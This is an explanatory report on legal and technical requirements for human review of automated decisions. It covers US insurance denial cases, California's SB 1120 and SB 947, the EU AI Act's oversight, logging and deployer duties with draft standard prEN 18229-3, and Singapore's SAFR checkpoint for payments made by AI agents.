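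No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. In May 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for class certification in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). In the latest dispute, the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, opposes UnitedHealth's attempt to add a filed-rate defence, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. One of the plaintiffs' measures of damages is how much customers overpaid for their plans. On this theory, customers paid for plans that included a doctor's decision, so they would not need to prove that each denial was wrong.

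### What state laws now require

California responded with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. It prohibits AI, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Because the law covers other software tools, Cigna would gain little by arguing that PXDX is not an algorithm. State law already reserved these denials for licensed professionals, as the Cigna case shows. SB 1120 adds that the professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances. A doctor who sees only two codes and a button lacks the information to do this, even with more time.

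State regulators can inspect the tools. The Department of Managed Health Care, which supervises most Californian health plans, can impose administrative penalties, and a wilful violation by a plan is a crime. But SB 1120 sets no minimum review time, and it does not require insurers to record how long a doctor spent on a case or which documents she opened. An insurer could stop producing scorecards like Cigna's, and inspectors would then have little evidence of a doctor's review beyond her signature.

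Other states have written the duty differently. Arizona's HB 2175 requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, which comes close to banning batch signatures. Texas's SB 815 prohibits an automated system from making an adverse decision, even in part. The state's insurance commissioner can inspect the use of such systems at any time and penalise violations. The Texas rule is hard to apply when software flags claims for denial and a doctor signs them all. The insurer will say that the doctor made the decision, and the regulator will again need evidence of what she did.

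California also enacted AB 1979, on clinical judgment, in 2026, and any such rule faces the same problem of proof.

State laws also leave many patients unprotected. Drozd allowed the California claim to proceed because the rule on licensed professionals regulates insurance, which ERISA leaves to the states. That exception generally does not apply when employers pay their workers' claims themselves and hire a company like Cigna only to administer the plan. The Minnesota ruling suggests that state laws would not help most Medicare Advantage patients either. Medicare has its own rule that a qualified professional must review such denials, but the patients suing over nH Predict have so far had to rely on the wording of a document that UnitedHealth wrote.

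## The EU AI Act's human oversight duty and its draft technical standard

The EU's AI Act addresses human review at an earlier stage than the American insurance laws do, because it also binds the company that builds the system. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, but does not require a person to approve every output. European standards bodies are drafting a technical standard, prEN 18229-3, to turn this general duty into checkable requirements. The draft may still change, and the duty will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

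High-risk AI systems are those in categories that carry the Act's strictest duties, such as hiring or credit scoring. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. At the loan desk from the first section, the software vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

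### What the provider must build in

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* begins by requiring the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. A loan officer who signs 200 refusals a day without opening the files may well be misusing the system in a foreseeable way, since automation bias is a familiar problem and the Act mentions it.

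Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the vendor might design a screen that shows the applicant's payslip next to the system's income figure, and might instruct the bank to give each officer no more than 60 files a day. The vendor pays for the screen, but the bank pays the several extra salaries needed to meet the file limit, which the vendor only has to describe in the manual.

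Article 14(4) then requires the provider to supply the system in a way that gives the people who oversee it five listed abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability | What it could mean at the loan desk |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | The officer knows that the score is less reliable for self-employed applicants, and can see that refusals have doubled since Monday |
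| Remain aware of automation bias | Her training covers it, and the screen does not present the score as a fact |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows what a score of 40 means and which factors lowered it |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can approve an applicant whom the system recommended refusing |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can halt the refusals without leaving half of the day's letters in the post |

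The second ability, awareness of automation bias, is the weakest of the five, because an officer can have it and still sign every refusal. The others are more useful to an inspector, who can ask the officer to demonstrate them by explaining or overriding a score. But all five describe only what the officer is able to do, and applicants are no better off if the officer never uses these abilities.

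### Why the Act does not require approval of every output

Article 14 gives the overseer powers without specifying when she should use them. People must be *able* to oversee the system, and they can decide "in any particular situation" to disregard its output. In Baum and Laux's terms, the Act requires a switch. The bank could still comply with Article 14 if it let refusals go out by default while an officer watched and could stop them, although Article 22 of the GDPR might prohibit this.

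Article 14(5) is the only part of Article 14 that requires human confirmation before a deployer acts on a system's output. It covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

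The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and these are the areas where a false match could do the most damage. When police identify people after the event, for instance from recorded footage, Article 26 still bars them from making a decision with adverse legal effects for someone based solely on the system's output.

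There are good reasons not to require an approval gate everywhere. High-risk systems also include safety components in products, some of which have to react faster than a person can read a message. Requiring approval for every output would also create long queues, in which approval fatigue develops. But the EDPS's *TechDispatch* (2025) describes oversight during live operation as potentially the most consequential kind, because an operator can still step in before the output takes effect. Under Article 14, an applicant has this protection only if the vendor and the bank choose to provide it, or if a court or regulator decides that nothing less would be proportionate.

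### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the bank's own duties. As a deployer, the bank must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". This is stricter than the Act's general rule on AI literacy. That rule was amended in July 2026 and now requires companies only to support their staff's learning, not to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

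Article 26 does not mention workload, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. A regulator who objected to 200 files a day would have to argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, or point to a limit in the vendor's instructions, which the bank must follow. That reading of "necessary support" seems sound to me in ordinary language, but no court has tested it.

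The weakest part of many companies' preparation may be their evidence of human oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof. A chart shows who is responsible for oversight, but not whether that person has the training or authority to disagree with the system.

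Deployers must also monitor the system as the instructions describe. If the bank has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Financial institutions satisfy the basic monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. Deployers that use a listed high-risk system to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people, so a loan applicant should at least learn that a system was involved. She does not first have to show that the decision was solely automated, which some of her rights under the GDPR require.

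### What the logs must show

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the Act's text, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 12*, the logs should help to identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, support the provider's monitoring after the sale, and let the deployer monitor how the system operates. The article does not list checking whether a reviewer did her job as a purpose of the logs.

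Remote biometric identification is again the exception. Its logs must identify the people who verified a match, according to The Art of Service's summary, *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12*. Article 12 does not expressly require a log to name the officer who signed a loan refusal or to record how long she had the file open. An insurer or bank could therefore comply with Article 12 without producing anything like Cigna's timing records.

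A draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, also focuses on the machine. The sample text of *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the European standards body CEN, defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The contents page in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has only one heading that mentions reviewers, "Natural persons involved in review", and it is in the part on biometric identification. Another clause covers events that help deployers monitor the system, which could in principle include reviewers' actions.

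*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of this kind are not enough, because current practice records inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, while many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. At the bank, such a log might show that the system recommended a refusal at 10:02 and that the letter went out at 10:03, but not whether the officer looked at the payslip in between.

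Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. This is short compared with the six years between the French complaint against Uber and the Dutch fine. The logging draft would go further when a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, requiring the logs to be kept until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it.

### How a standard becomes checkable law

"Effectively overseen" is too vague for a tester to apply, but a technical standard can break it down into requirements that a system clearly passes or fails. A hypothetical standard could require an override to take effect before the system sends any letter. A tester could then trigger the override and check whether a letter goes out.

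A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, develops the standards for the AI Act. Experts write a draft, and a consultant assesses it against a common checklist, as CEN-CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)* describes. National standards bodies then collect comments and vote in a public enquiry. A second, formal vote normally follows. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed that JTC 21 could skip that vote if the enquiry is positive, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025).

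The standard takes legal effect only after it has been published and the EU has cited it in the Official Journal. From then on, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which has to disprove conformity, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies may show compliance in another way, but they then have to make the whole case themselves.

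The presumption has two limits that matter for human review. It applies only "to the extent that those standards cover" the legal requirements, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*. For high-risk systems, it also covers only the requirements for the system itself, including Articles 12 and 14, and not the deployer's duties in Article 26, which are in a different part of the Act. The vendor could therefore rely on the presumption for its approval screen, but the bank would still have to show that its officers have the competence and authority to use it.

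### The draft on human oversight

The oversight standard began as part of a larger document. In December 2025, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, still referred to a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. The *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from ISS, Serbia's standards body, records that by March 2026 there was a separate third part on transparency and human oversight. The version now open for comment, prEN 18229-3, covers only human oversight.

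DIN, the German standards body, sells the full draft standard and publishes its contents page in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The page gives only headings, which show what topics the draft covers but not what its clauses require.

| Part of the draft | Topics in the headings |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Risk scenarios, reaction timeframe, technical infeasibility of real-time intervention, overload and conflict |
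| Categories of measure | Retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention, continuous monitoring |
| Measures for the deployer | Conditions and documentation, limits on residual risk, notifications |
| Automation bias | Awareness, testing |
| Intervention functions | Disregard, override, reverse, safe state transition |
| Remote biometric identification | Prevention of unreviewed outputs, independence and competence of reviewers |

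Testing for automation bias is the most interesting topic, because Article 14 mentions only awareness of it. The contents page does not show who would have to run the test, whether it would involve real reviewers, or whether there is a pass mark. Approval before an output takes effect is not one of the three general categories of measure, though a clause could still cover it.

The British standards body BSI states in its scope description for *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* that the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft is therefore aimed chiefly at vendors, but it could still affect the bank indirectly. A vendor that specifies measures for deployers passes them on in its instructions, which Article 26 obliges the bank to follow.

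BSI published the draft for comment on 30 July 2026. DIN followed on 7 August, and the German comment period runs to 7 October. The draft is thus at the enquiry stage, and providers cannot use it to claim a presumption of conformity. It is separate from ISO/IEC 42105, the international guidance on human oversight.

### The new timetable

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because the standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities in time. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product law.

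The standards may be ready only just in time. The logging draft reached its enquiry stage on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the due date of 12 February 2025 listed in CEN's entry. CEN plans to publish that standard on 30 May 2027, about a year after the enquiry began. If the oversight draft takes equally long from enquiry to publication, it will appear around the start of August 2027, four months before the first duties apply, and will still need to be cited in the Official Journal. Skipping the formal vote could save some time, though a large number of critical comments could cause further delay.

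If the standards are not ready, *Article 41* of the Act allows the European Commission to adopt its own common specifications under certain conditions. Companies can use national guidance in the meantime, including the guideline AESIA wrote for this period, but following such guidance does not give them the presumption of conformity.

If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A vendor that launches its loan software in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 14 for some time. How long may depend on whether retraining the model counts as a significant design change, which is likely to be disputed.

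### Who checks, and what a breach can cost

For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own system before selling it, so nobody outside the provider has to test the loan officer's approval screen before the bank starts to use it. Notified bodies (independent organisations that a member state designates to assess conformity) have a role under Annex III only for biometric systems. Even there, Article 43 of the Act lets a provider choose self-assessment if it has applied the harmonised standards. For AI in regulated products, the procedure follows the relevant product law, which may involve an outside assessor.

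Market surveillance authorities, usually national ones, carry out outside checks later. The Commission's AI Office takes over, with some exceptions, when the same company or group has developed both the AI system and the general-purpose model underneath it. The AI Office can request information, inspect premises and impose fines. A bank that buys such a system from an outside vendor remains under national supervision, so the AI Office may examine the approval screen while a national authority examines the officers who use it.

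Under Article 99 of the Act, a provider that breaches Article 14 or a deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A company with Uber's turnover of €44.5 billion would face a maximum fine of about €1.3 billion. The duties do not apply yet, so authorities have not used these powers, but the GDPR's record suggests that a high maximum does not by itself lead to frequent fines.

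### Does the Act cover too little?

The Act's oversight duty applies only to listed uses, which exclude much of what companies do with AI. An agent that pays suppliers or changes a shop's prices can make expensive mistakes, but Article 14 does not require anyone to oversee it. A system in a listed category is also exempt if it poses no significant risk under the conditions in Article 6(3). The provider makes this assessment itself, but must document it and register the system. For AI in some regulated products, the Commission can limit specific requirements, including those of Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection.

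Defenders of the list can reply that it concentrates the burden where a wrong decision does the most harm to people's rights and safety. EU lawmakers concluded in 2026 that compliance was more burdensome than expected, even with this narrow scope. Other laws also cover some of what the list omits, including Article 22 of the GDPR for significant decisions about individuals. The draft standard is not specific to any sector, so a company could require its suppliers to follow it for systems outside the list.

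These replies justify the list as a policy for protecting people, but they do not make Article 14 a general standard for enterprise AI. For example, a shop that loses money through its pricing agent's mistake would have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

### Does Article 14 work for AI agents?

Article 14 refers to an "output" that a person can interpret, disregard or reverse. This fits a loan recommendation well but is harder to apply to an agent that reads 500 job applications, emails some candidates, books interviews and rejects the rest. A recruiter who presses stop at ten o'clock cannot recall the rejections sent at nine. She may also struggle to say what a safe state would be if half the candidates have interview slots and the others have heard nothing.

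Timing is also a problem, because the provider must identify oversight measures before it puts the system on the market, when the vendor of a general-purpose agent may not know that a customer will use it for hiring. The Act treats deployers as providers in certain circumstances, so the customer may then count as the provider. The duty would then fall on the company that knows how the agent is used, but that company may have no access to the parts of the agent it would need to change.

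The Act's oversight duty can adapt to AI agents. The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy", and Article 14 requires oversight to match the level of autonomy. A provider could meet the duty by letting an agent sort applications by itself but making it wait for approval before it sends a rejection. The draft standard's headings on reaction time and on cases where real-time intervention is infeasible suggest that its drafters have at least considered systems that act faster than people can.

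Article 14 can cover agents, but it gives little help with the main design decision, which is where the agent must stop and wait. It leaves that choice to the provider. Two vendors could sell similar hiring agents, one that requires human approval before every rejection and one with only a stop button, and both could argue that their measures were proportionate.

### How effective is "effective"?

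The Act does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the main requirements as abilities, such as interpreting outputs correctly and overriding decisions when necessary, and notes that standards to guide testing are still being developed. A tester could show a loan officer 20 scores and ask her what they mean, but it is much harder to establish whether she would notice the one wrong score among 200 on a busy afternoon.

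A single threshold in the Act would probably have been a mistake, because a detection rate of 80% might be excellent for subtle errors in loan files but unacceptable for false face matches. EU product laws often state a general requirement and leave the technical detail to standards, which are easier to revise. A provider can also set its own target for a particular system, and an authority can then ask why it chose that figure and whether the system meets it.

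The final wording of prEN 18229-3 is therefore unusually important. Suppose it requires a vendor to test for automation bias and record the results, but sets no pass mark and no method for choosing one. A vendor whose test reviewers missed most of the errors could still comply with that clause, and unless another clause covered the problem, an authority would have to overcome the presumption of conformity to challenge the design. If the standard instead requires the vendor to justify a minimum detection rate and meet it, inspectors will be able to check "effective" against a threshold without any change to the Act.

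## California's rules on human review of automated decisions

California has two new rules on human review of automated decisions. Under the state privacy agency's regulations, which companies must follow from 1 January 2027, a company that properly involves a person in a decision is exempt from most of the duties attached to automated decisions. Under SB 947, a labour law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, an employer that relies mainly on software to discipline or dismiss somebody must have a person check the result. SB 947 applies from 1 July 2027, and many dismissals will then fall within the scope of both rules.

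Suppose a warehouse company in California with 3,000 employees uses software to score its pickers, the workers who collect goods for orders, from their handheld scanner logs. In August 2027, the software recommends dismissing a picker whose speed has been far below target for four weeks. The two rules give her manager different reasons to look closely at that recommendation.

### The privacy regulations: human involvement as a way out

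The regulations cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. As Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, explains, a company substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement". For a person's involvement to count, the reviewer must meet three conditions:

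- She knows how to interpret and use the output.
- She reviews and analyses the output together with other relevant information.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

According to Argento, Gordon and Ray's *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Create New Compliance Challenges*, the regulations generally apply to for-profit companies that have annual revenue above $26.6 million or process large volumes of personal data. They cover employers' decisions on hiring, pay, work assignments, promotion and dismissal, and apply to simple rule-based tools as well as AI.

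If nobody at the warehouse meets the three conditions, the company must first assess whether the privacy risks of its software outweigh the benefits. It must also tell the picker in advance how the software makes decisions and, if she asks afterwards, explain how the software reached the decision about her. She can opt out of the automated decision unless the company offers her an appeal to a human reviewer, who must meet the same conditions and consider whatever she submits. The regulations therefore allow a company to let software dismiss people, as long as a person will reconsider the case on request.

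If the manager meets the three conditions, those notice, access and opt-out duties do not apply. Argento and colleagues advise employers to weigh the burden of real review against the burden of complying with the duties. They think review is feasible when a manager evaluates individual employees, but may be impractical when software ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs. Article 22 of the GDPR creates a similar incentive for human review, though California's regulations define the reviewer's task more closely.

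Leaving decisions to a person does not exempt an employer from every requirement. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, certain automated processing based on systematic observation of employees separately triggers a risk assessment. The warehouse tracks its pickers through their scanners all day, so it may need a risk assessment even if a manager decides every dismissal.

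### How much the three conditions demand

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* would have covered a score that a human reviewer used as "a primary factor" in a decision. After businesses and others asked for a narrower definition, the agency limited the rules to decisions made without human involvement. It called these a higher-risk use and said the change would simplify implementation.

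This assumes that a person's presence makes a decision much safer, which critics dispute. The Greenlining Institute (2025), a racial justice group, points out that licensed appraisers sign off on automated home valuations before homeowners see them. It reports that Black homeowners in formerly redlined neighbourhoods still receive valuations 21–23% below those of similar white homeowners. This suggests that a professional's signature is weak protection, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the software or the appraiser.

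The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* records objections to the final wording and the agency's replies. Some businesses found "human involvement" too vague and warned that a reviewer might be unable to examine all "relevant" information. They wanted the rule to require only that a reviewer be equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate, without having to review every result. The agency rejected this proposal but said that a reviewer need not analyse "all" information.

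Critics on the other side asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources, and that developers give them a thorough description of the system's logic. The agency did not change the text because it considers "devoting the necessary time and resources" to be already part of analysing an output. That reading would support a case against a manager who approves dismissals in a few seconds. But the agency gave it in a reply to a comment, not in the definition, so a company could dispute how much weight it carries.

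The agency also calls its definition a "performance-based standard", but that seems generous because none of the three conditions concerns how many errors the reviewer catches.

Compliance may also be hard to verify. The agency says that a business cannot "self-certify out of coverage", since wrongly treating itself as exempt would violate the law. But the business is the first to decide whether it is covered, and a picker who receives no notice has little reason to question that decision. The digital rights group CDT (2025) cites New York City's experience with its hiring software law, which applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. A 2024 study of 391 employers found that this wording made it hard to verify who was complying. An employer that published nothing might have been breaking the law, or might have decided that the law did not apply.

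### SB 947 step by step

SB 947 starts from the abandoned idea that a decision can need regulating even when a person takes part in it. The California Federation of Labor Unions was the source of the bill, according to a floor analysis from the California Legislature (2026). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), sets out the following sequence for discipline and dismissal:

1. The employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system.
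2. If it "primarily relies" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other information, such as personnel files, managers' evaluations, samples of work or witness interviews.
3. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to make the decision.
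4. When the employer tells the employee about the decision, it must hand over a separate written notice. This must state that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name a human contact and mention the ban on retaliation.
5. If the employee asks, the employer must provide a "meaningful, objective description" of the employee's own data that the system used.

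The reviewer must finish before the employee is told of the decision, because the notice has to report a completed review. This requires a human in the loop, in the strict sense, for dismissals that rest mainly on software. The third step also gives the reviewer unusual power. If the picker's manager finds her score misleading, his superiors may not use it to dismiss her, though they could still dismiss her on other grounds.

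Unlike the privacy regulations, SB 947 does not require the reviewer to understand the system or have any particular training. But it is broader in scope. It applies to public and private employers of any size and to tools not marketed as AI, according to CDF Labor Law (2026), a firm that represents employers. Employers and unions can opt out through a collective agreement, but only if the agreement explicitly waives the law and protects workers from algorithmic management. SB 947 also exempts some aircraft, defence and space work under federal requirements.

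Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. They changed "worker" to "employee" and removed most references to "deactivation", as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The final law therefore probably does not protect app drivers who count as independent contractors, although Europe's leading cases on automated dismissal concerned such drivers. Legislators also replaced a right to a copy of the last 12 months of data with a right to a description.

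### One dismissal under both rules

The outcome for the picker depends on what her manager does.

| What happens at the warehouse | Privacy regulations | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| The software dismisses her and nobody reviews it | Allowed, with a risk assessment, advance notice, access to an explanation, and an opt-out or human appeal | Prohibited |
| The manager clicks "approve" without opening her file | Same duties as above, because he analysed nothing | Unlawful, because nobody corroborated the output |
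| The manager understands the score, checks it against the scanner logs and her file, and could refuse | Notice, access and opt-out duties do not apply | Lawful if she gets the notice |
| The manager finds that her scanner was faulty for three of the four weeks | Those duties do not apply, even if he dismisses her anyway | The company may not use the score to dismiss her |

The last case shows the difference between the two rules most clearly. Under the privacy regulations, all that matters is whether the manager was properly involved, and he was, whatever he then decided. Under SB 947, what he found has a consequence.

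In the third case, the picker loses her rights under the privacy regulations because her manager did his job, but she still receives a notice under SB 947. SB 947 lets employers that give its notices skip substantially similar ones under other state laws, but the privacy agency's regulations still apply to the companies they cover.

A company may still be able to avoid both sets of notices. It could argue that the manager was properly involved, which would take the decision outside the privacy regulations. It could also argue that it did not "primarily" rely on the software, because his judgment mattered more than the score. Both claims might be true, but if they are false, the picker will probably not find out, because the company will not treat either rule as requiring it to tell her that a score played a part.

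### Can anyone enforce SB 947?

The law does not define "primarily relies". Suppose the software lists the 30 slowest pickers, and a manager reads their files and dismisses ten. The manager chose whom to dismiss, but only from the software's list, so a dismissed worker could claim that the employer relied primarily on the software, while the employer could claim that it relied primarily on the manager's review.

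SB 947 partly solves this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. A company with no record of what its managers looked at could lose on this point, as Uber did in Amsterdam. This may be the strongest part of the law, because it gives employers a reason to keep evidence without requiring a log.

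However, the clause appears to contain a drafting error. It applies when an employer used a system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the duties concern a "disciplinary or termination decision". An employer could argue that the burden does not shift when it dismisses somebody for a non-disciplinary reason, such as low output. A court might well reject this argument, since the same sentence later mentions termination, but employees would have been safer if the legislature had corrected the word.

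The test for corroboration is also weak, since the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. If a score reflects 60 items an hour, the manager can confirm it from the scanner log. This would catch a calculation error or a mix-up between two employees, but not a faulty scanner or the fact that the picker had spent the month training new colleagues. An earlier version, described in a bill analysis by the California Legislature, required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information. That wording would have made it much harder for a manager to rely on the log alone.

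The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a careful review takes a manager two hours and costs the warehouse $100. If each unreviewed dismissal counts as one violation, skipping the review saves money unless the company expects a penalty in more than one case in five. On that basis, an employer that dismisses 200 people a year would owe at most $100,000 a year for missing reviews. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a missing review and a missing notice might count as two violations.

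The Labor Commissioner, who heads the state's labour standards enforcement, can order temporary relief during an investigation, which might include keeping the picker in her job. In a civil action, the commissioner or a public prosecutor can seek an injunction, punitive damages and attorney's fees. These remedies could matter much more than the $500 penalty, but they depend on a public body choosing to act. An earlier version of the bill required the commissioner to enforce the law, but the enacted version only authorises her to.

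SB 947 gives employees no express right to sue. An earlier version let workers claim damages in court, but legislators removed this, according to CalMatters' record of the amendments. California's Private Attorneys General Act may offer another route, because it lets employees seek civil penalties on the state's behalf for many breaches of the Labor Code. SB 947 is part of that code but does not mention the Act, so courts may have to decide whether the Act applies. Otherwise, the picker can complain to the Labor Commissioner and is protected from retaliation for doing so, but she cannot make the commissioner take her case.

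### The SB 7 veto and the argument over scope

SB 947 was Senator Jerry McNerney's second attempt. His earlier bill, SB 7, would also have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). The National Law Review reports that SB 7 would have required employers to tell employees and job applicants in writing that they were using AI for employment decisions. Employees and applicants would have learned about the software even if the employer thought a person had made the real decision.

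Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) quotes his objection that the bill "proposes overly broad restrictions" on how employers may use these tools. He shared the concerns behind it but said the privacy agency's forthcoming regulations "partially covered" some of the uses. According to Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, he thought the bill was too broad, duplicated existing rules and could harm businesses.

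The objection about breadth had some merit, since requiring notice for every score used in hiring or scheduling would produce many notices that few people read. The objection about duplication was weaker, because the privacy regulations require notice and an opt-out only when human involvement is missing, and SB 7 was partly about decisions in which a manager follows the software. Mintz notes that Newsom did not elaborate on how far the regulations would cover such decisions.

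McNerney returned in February 2026 with a bill on discipline and dismissal (Crowell & Moring, *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")*, 2026). Supporters argued that employers were adopting AI to save money and that workers needed protection from abuses. McNerney's office called the bill the first such law in the nation (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). Employers still opposed the bill, even though it was narrower. The California Hospital Association, for instance, lists itself as opposing it through a coalition (*Bill Tracker*, 2026). The final votes were 53 to 14 in the Assembly and 28 to 10 in the Senate.

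### Colorado and the federal threat

As enacted in 2024, Colorado's AI Act required companies that use high-risk AI systems to let people appeal adverse decisions on matters such as jobs and loans, with human review if technically feasible. A dismissed worker in Colorado would have had to request that review, whereas a California employer must provide a human reviewer before telling her she is dismissed. In 2025 Colorado's legislators postponed the Act until 30 June 2026 while they debated changes, so the 2024 wording may not match a company's present duties.

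Federal action could weaken such state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's law for criticism. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress would have to override the statute, or a court would have to find that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

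SB 947 may be harder for Congress to override than a law on AI models, because states have long regulated dismissals and the duty also applies to ordinary statistical software. But this depends on how Congress words any override. The moratorium the House passed in 2025 covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI, and similar wording could cover SB 947.

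## Voluntary routes: Singapore's finance framework, ISO guidance, certification and contracts

None of the laws discussed so far requires a person to approve payments that a company's AI agent makes to suppliers. Most other routine business uses, such as ordering stock or changing prices, also fall outside these laws. A standard could still develop for these uses if industry bodies write one and customers, insurers or auditors insist on it. One of the most detailed attempts is a framework from Singapore's financial sector for deciding when an agent's action must wait for a person.

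### How Singapore's framework checks a payment

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) on 3 July 2026. "Runtime" is the moment when an AI agent tries to act. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, MAS developed the paper with Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. Fintech News Singapore reports that the paper is aimed at agents that can act on their own, for example by initiating payments or approving credit applications, not at systems that only make recommendations.

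SAFR places a checkpoint between the agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the checkpoint's four parts, and Boksic's *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (2026) quotes much of the technical detail. Boksic's article is partly an advertisement, published on the website of Treblle, which sells software that records traffic between programs.

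Suppose a bank's agent pays the bank's suppliers. The firm that services its cash machines sends an invoice for S$40,000 with a new account number. Under SAFR, the payment would go through roughly these steps:

1. The agent fills in a "governance envelope", a structured record of the payment it proposes, its reasons and its evidence. The envelope lists the tools the agent used, the data it retrieved and the checks it performed.
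2. The checkpoint looks up the agent in a register. It makes no other check until it has confirmed which agent is asking.
3. The checkpoint retrieves the relevant rules from the "controls repository", which is the bank's own rulebook. Some rules are exact, such as a limit of S$50,000 per payment. Others need an estimate, such as whether the evidence in the envelope is good enough.
4. A "disposition engine" applies the rules and chooses one of four outcomes. Five factors affect the choice: whether the bank can reverse the payment, how large it is, how badly it could affect customers, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is.
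5. The account is new and a transfer is hard to recall, so the engine sends the payment to a clerk. She phones the supplier on a number from the bank's own records, then approves or rejects the payment.
6. An audit log records the decision in a form that reveals any later tampering.

The bank sets its own rules, so another bank could treat the same invoice differently. For this bank, the four outcomes might look like this:

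| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The payment goes out | A monthly bill of S$2,000, paid to the usual account |
| Observe | The payment goes out, with a flag for monitoring | The same bill, but 30% higher than usual |
| Escalate | The payment waits for a person | S$40,000 to a new account |
| Deny | The checkpoint blocks the payment | S$80,000, which is above the agent's limit |

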